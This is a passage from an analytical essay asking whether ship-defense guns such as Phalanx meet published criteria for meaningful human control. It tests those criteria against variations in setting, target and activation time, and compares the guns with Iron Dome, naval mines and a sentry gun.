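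Patriot is their best example of practice filling in a vague rule. A 1987 US law requires an "affirmative human decision" before such missile defenses fire, but nobody defined the phrase, and the army satisfied it with a "warm body" at the console. "Meaningful human control" is at least as vague, and practice could fill it in the same way.

This shows that standards can slip, but not that the guns made the published criteria lenient. That claim would be stronger with a record of somebody dropping or softening a condition because Phalanx would have failed it, but Bode and Watts do not offer one. Docherty's remarks about existing systems are suggestive but not conclusive. Military practice has not always been permissive either. The Pentagon refused to field a loitering weapon that had passed its tests, and Stark's crew normally avoided automatic mode because it endangered passing aircraft.

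A norm that grew out of habit can still be good. Sailors may have learned from experience that automatic fire at missiles is safe in open water. To show that the norm is wrong, Bode and Watts need their separate evidence that operators cannot supervise such weapons well, and most of that evidence comes from larger systems in busier airspace.

Crootof takes the lack of protest as a sign that the weapons are lawful, while Bode and Watts take it as a sign that people have stopped noticing how little the operator does. The lack of protest fits both views, but it also fits the simpler possibility that most people knew little about how the guns work.

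### Arguing about definitions

Enemark complains that arguments over the word "autonomy" displace discussion of the reasons for permitting a weapon. His complaint also applies to people who defend a weapon because it is not "fully" autonomous. A machine that takes over only some of a weapon's functions may still leave people with too little control.

His complaint applies to both sides of the debate over these guns. Britain's old definition let the government exclude Phalanx without examining how crews used it. A campaigner who calls Phalanx an autonomous weapon hasn't shown that anything is wrong with it either. Both sides still have to base their reasons on what the gun fires at, where it is, and what its crew can do.

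The phrase "meaningful human control" was supposed to help with this. *Filling the Empty Box*, an article from the European Society of International Law, explains that the phrase lets negotiators avoid the dispute over autonomy and automation and turn to the more manageable question of what kind of control people should have over weapons in general. The article also says the phrase has a "constructive ambiguity" that helps states with different positions talk to each other.

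*A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) illustrates the problem with that ambiguity using three imaginary states. State X thinks that a person must approve each action, State Y that a person must be able to veto it, and State Z that programming the weapon is control enough. All three could sign a declaration in favor of meaningful human control. Phalanx in automatic mode would fail State X's test and pass the other two. The dispute has moved from the meaning of "autonomous" to that of "meaningful", and a navy can still choose the reading that suits its weapons.

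### When a principle may bend to a case

Fitting a principle to a case is sometimes reasonable. People can be surer of a particular judgement than of any general rule, and if a rule has a plainly wrong implication, they have reason to change it. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state people reach by revising their rules and judgements in light of each other until the two agree.

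Crootof's 2016 article cites three minimum conditions for meaningful human control that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control set out in 2014. The commander or operator must be fully aware of the situation in the target area. Someone must actively think about the attack, with enough time to consider the target and the likely harm. There must be a way to stop the attack quickly.

Crootof objects that many existing weapons would fail these conditions. She cites Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's observation that nobody has been able to call back a projectile since the first person threw a rock in anger. A condition that rules out rocks, arrows and shells cannot be a minimum for all weapons. The objection is fair, but it supports automatic weapons less than it seems to, because a person who throws a rock has at least chosen the target.

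Her objection would be circular if it rested only on the fact that armed forces already own the weapons, but she also argues that the strict conditions could get people killed. Defensive weapons work because they can react before anyone knows about the threat, and waiting for a person would expose troops to unnecessary danger. She concludes that states should reject any definition of human control that increases the risk to soldiers and civilians.

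This gives an independent reason to relax the rule for missiles. It does not help with a slow boat, since the crew loses little by waiting for a decision. It also does not settle what to do when a fast track might be either a missile or a friendly jet. Waiting endangers the ship and firing endangers the jet, and Crootof does not explain how to weigh the two risks.

The committee's treatment of the guns is harder to defend. An operator with eight seconds between radar lock and firing can hardly think about the nature of the target and the likely harm, so Phalanx seems to fail the second condition against a Mach 2 missile. Yet the committee defended such weapons, also in 2014, on the grounds that their surroundings are predictable and the risk to civilians is low, neither of which is among the three conditions. It could have said that the guns are acceptable without meaningful human control,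 or that firing at a missile requires less control than firing at a person. Instead it kept its strict minimum conditions and still accepted the guns, which suggests that it was more confident in that verdict than in the conditions.

Changing a principle to fit a case is legitimate if the reason for the change does not refer to the particular weapon, if people apply that reason to other weapons too, and if they remain willing to change their minds about the original case. The reasoning is circular if only custom supports the judgement, or if somebody adjusts the rule to fit a weapon and then cites the rule as proof that the weapon is acceptable.

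Criteria calibrated on Phalanx may be useful for judging a new drone, but they would not provide independent evidence that a crew controls Phalanx. Similarly, someone who marks a thermometer's scale by putting it in boiling water can use it to measure the temperature of a bath, but not to prove that water boils at 100 degrees.

### A gun with no name or history

A reviewer can test whether habit influences the verdict by grading a description that leaves out the gun's name and age. The description might read: "A warship carries a short-range gun. In automatic mode, the gun fires without an order at anything that could hit the ship and is approaching at a speed within set limits. It does not identify what it is firing at. The crew chooses the speed limits and can stop the gun, but may have only a few seconds to do so."

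A reviewer who followed Amoroso and Tamburrini's three arguments would probably pass this gun for use against missiles in open water. That part of the verdict does not depend on the gun's reputation.

Before approving a new weapon, the reviewer would also want to know how the crew will keep friendly aircraft away, how long automatic mode will stay on, and how often trained operators stop the gun when it picks the wrong target. None of this information is in the public record for Phalanx. Docherty passed it, together with the rocket defense Iron Dome, in a single paragraph that cites no figures for errors, hours of use or successful vetoes. Reviewers would probably demand more evidence for a gun they could not identify.

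Leaving out the history is somewhat unfair, because the gun is publicly known to have hit only four friendly ships and aircraft in more than 40 years. That record is some evidence of safety but much weaker evidence of human control.

Newer weapons provide a real version of this test. Iron Dome entered service in 2011, about thirty years after Phalanx, and Docherty accepted both for the same four reasons. Germany's land-based MANTIS gun automatically detects, tracks and shoots at projectiles close to a base, and Crootof lists it with Goalkeeper as a similar weapon. If acceptance depended on long service, these younger systems should face much more criticism than Phalanx does. They appear not to, which supports the case for principle, though they may have benefited from the older guns' acceptance.

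### One change at a time

If the verdict rests on principle, the grade should fall when one of the reasons for it no longer applies. The table starts with a gun on a crewed ship in open water, firing at missiles, with automatic mode on for a short time, and changes one thing in each row.

| Change | Does the grade fall? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A crowded strait | Yes | Civilians are nearby |
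| Two weeks in automatic mode | Usually | The commander's information goes out of date |
| Crewed boats as targets | Yes | People may die, and there is time to ask for approval |
| A learned classifier | Yes, if users cannot predict its choices | Users must understand the weapon |
| An uncrewed ship | Hardly, unless supervision gets worse | The criteria do not ask who is in danger |
| A base in a city | Yes, on paper | Debris and stray rounds may hit civilians |

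The strait and the boats give the clearest results. Enemark would accept lighter control in a low-clutter setting only if the weapon stays there, or if somebody can quickly remove it when the setting changes. A warship cannot leave a strait in a few seconds, but its crew can switch the gun to manual mode, which has the same effect. When the targets are boats, one of Docherty's four reasons no longer applies, because the gun is not firing at munitions.

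Leaving the gun in automatic mode for two weeks lowers its grade under most frameworks, but not all. A friendly jet flying at 550 knots could arrive from 100 nautical miles away in 11 minutes, so a commander would have to repeat the original check of the surroundings more than 1,800 times in those two weeks to keep it valid. Cook's test, however, counts time only from when people lose direct control. If the operator's veto counts as direct control, the gun gets the same score for time after two weeks as after two minutes, which gives the veto too much credit.

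Suppose a classifier trained on radar and camera data confused aircraft with missiles less often than the present rules do. Docherty would ban it if it were too complex for its users to understand. Crootof's view implies that states should be willing to use it, because they should not accept more accidents for the sake of more control. Shany and Shereshevsky reject the assumption that better compliance with the rules settles the matter. Their deeper disagreement is about whether human control is valuable in itself or only because it prevents wrongful deaths. This dispute mostly does not arise with the present guns, because their rules are simple and missiles have no crews.

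A gun gets much the same grade for human control on an uncrewed ship as on a crewed one, if an operator on shore has a good link and a clear picture. This is surprising, since protecting sailors is one of the main arguments for automatic fire, but the published lists of criteria leave out the lives that the gun is there to save. Self-defense is therefore a reason to accept less control, not a measure of how well people control the gun. That reason is weaker when only equipment is at stake, as when the American exemption is extended to uncrewed craft.

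The base in a city is the best evidence that acceptance influenced the verdict. The criteria call for tighter limits near civilians, and the Red Cross's 2026 text would rule out automatic mode there. But Iron Dome protects cities, and Docherty described its surroundings as "relatively controlled". She did not explain, but she may have meant the airspace, which a government can close, rather than the streets below. A reviewer who applied the criterion strictly would have asked where the debris falls.

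### Tank defenses, mines and sentry guns

Other weapons have some of the guns' features but not others, so they help to show which features matter.

Canellas and Haga compare Phalanx with a German system that protects land vehicles by launching fragmentation grenades at incoming missiles. The German system reacts in less than 400 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to assess the threat and stop the launch. A missile flying at 300 metres a second would travel about 120 metres in that time. Goalkeeper's reported 5.5 seconds is nearly 14 times as long.

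This system defends people by firing at missiles, and it finishes faster than Phalanx. Its speed removes any chance of a veto, so a short engagement is not a sign of good control. Whether the system is acceptable depends mainly on who is nearby, because fragments that would be harmless in an empty desert could kill soldiers or civilians in a street. Anyone who accepts it in the desert must also accept that a weapon can pass without a useful veto. The same must then be true of the guns in open water, so the override is not what makes them acceptable against the fastest missiles.

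Naval mines help test whether a weapon's age explains the verdict. Navies used them long before Phalanx, and like the gun, they are often defensive, follow simple rules and work at sea. They would still do badly on the criteria. A basic contact mine cannot distinguish a warship from a ferry, it may stay active for months or years, and nobody is watching it. Crootof describes a more advanced type, used by Russia and China, that releases a torpedo when a ship passes. The people who lay it do not know which ship it will attack.

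If the criteria simply rewarded long use, mines should do at least as well as the guns. They would do much worse, which supports the case for principle. States can also accept a weapon and still limit it, as they did with mines. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. The convention thus limits how long a weapon that navies used widely can remain dangerous without human control. No comparable international limit applies to automatic mode.

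South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun has nearly all the features that make ship-defense guns acceptable, but it targets people. It guards the demilitarized zone on the border with North Korea from a fixed position and treats everyone who enters as an enemy. It reportedly consults human supervisors before it fires, but it also has an automatic mode in which it can select and engage targets without them. Crootof thinks this mode might be lawful there, because civilians are not supposed to be in the zone. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots would ban the gun even with good supervision, because it uses sensor data to target people.

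Phalanx and the sentry gun both defend a known area under human supervision, but Phalanx is meant to hit missiles and the sentry gun is meant to hit people. So on the Campaign's view, the most important advantage of the ship-defense guns is that their intended targets are missiles. Navies give up that advantage when they use automatic mode against boats, helicopters or crewed aircraft.

### Which grounds survive

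If a gun fires only at missiles, that is a good reason to accept its automatic mode, whatever the gun's name or age. The same reason supports passing a newly built gun and explains why a sentry gun is more troubling. It no longer applies when the target has people aboard.

The restricted setting is also a good reason, but only while it stays restricted. Enemark does not consider the Harpy loitering munition to be under meaningful human control, even though its designers limited how long and how far it can fly, because it may not be possible to call it off if people unexpectedly come near its target. A warship's crew, by contrast, can notice an approaching ferry or airliner and switch the gun to manual mode. If nobody is paying attention, the gun has much the same fault as the Harpy.

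Human supervisors can therefore still watch the surroundings and change the gun's mode in time, but their last-second veto is of very little use when the target is a fast missile.

A short activation window is a sound reason to pass these guns because it keeps the commander's information current. The fact that each engagement is short doesn't support the verdict, since the German vehicle defense is faster than Phalanx and leaves people with even less control.

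Self-defense justifies taking some risk, especially when sailors would die if firing were delayed. But self-defense is not a form of human control and should not be credited as one.

The guns' long service does not justify the passing verdict. It shows that navies find them useful and that states have tolerated them, and it provides some evidence about accidents, but it cannot establish that an operator could recognize a friendly jet in eight seconds or that a commander's check of the surroundings is still valid after a week.

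The verdict on automatic fire at missiles in open water, for a limited time and with an attentive crew, thus rests mainly on principle. A general verdict that "Phalanx passes" also covers crowded straits, crewed targets and long periods in automatic mode, where most of the good reasons no longer apply and approval depends largely on familiarity.
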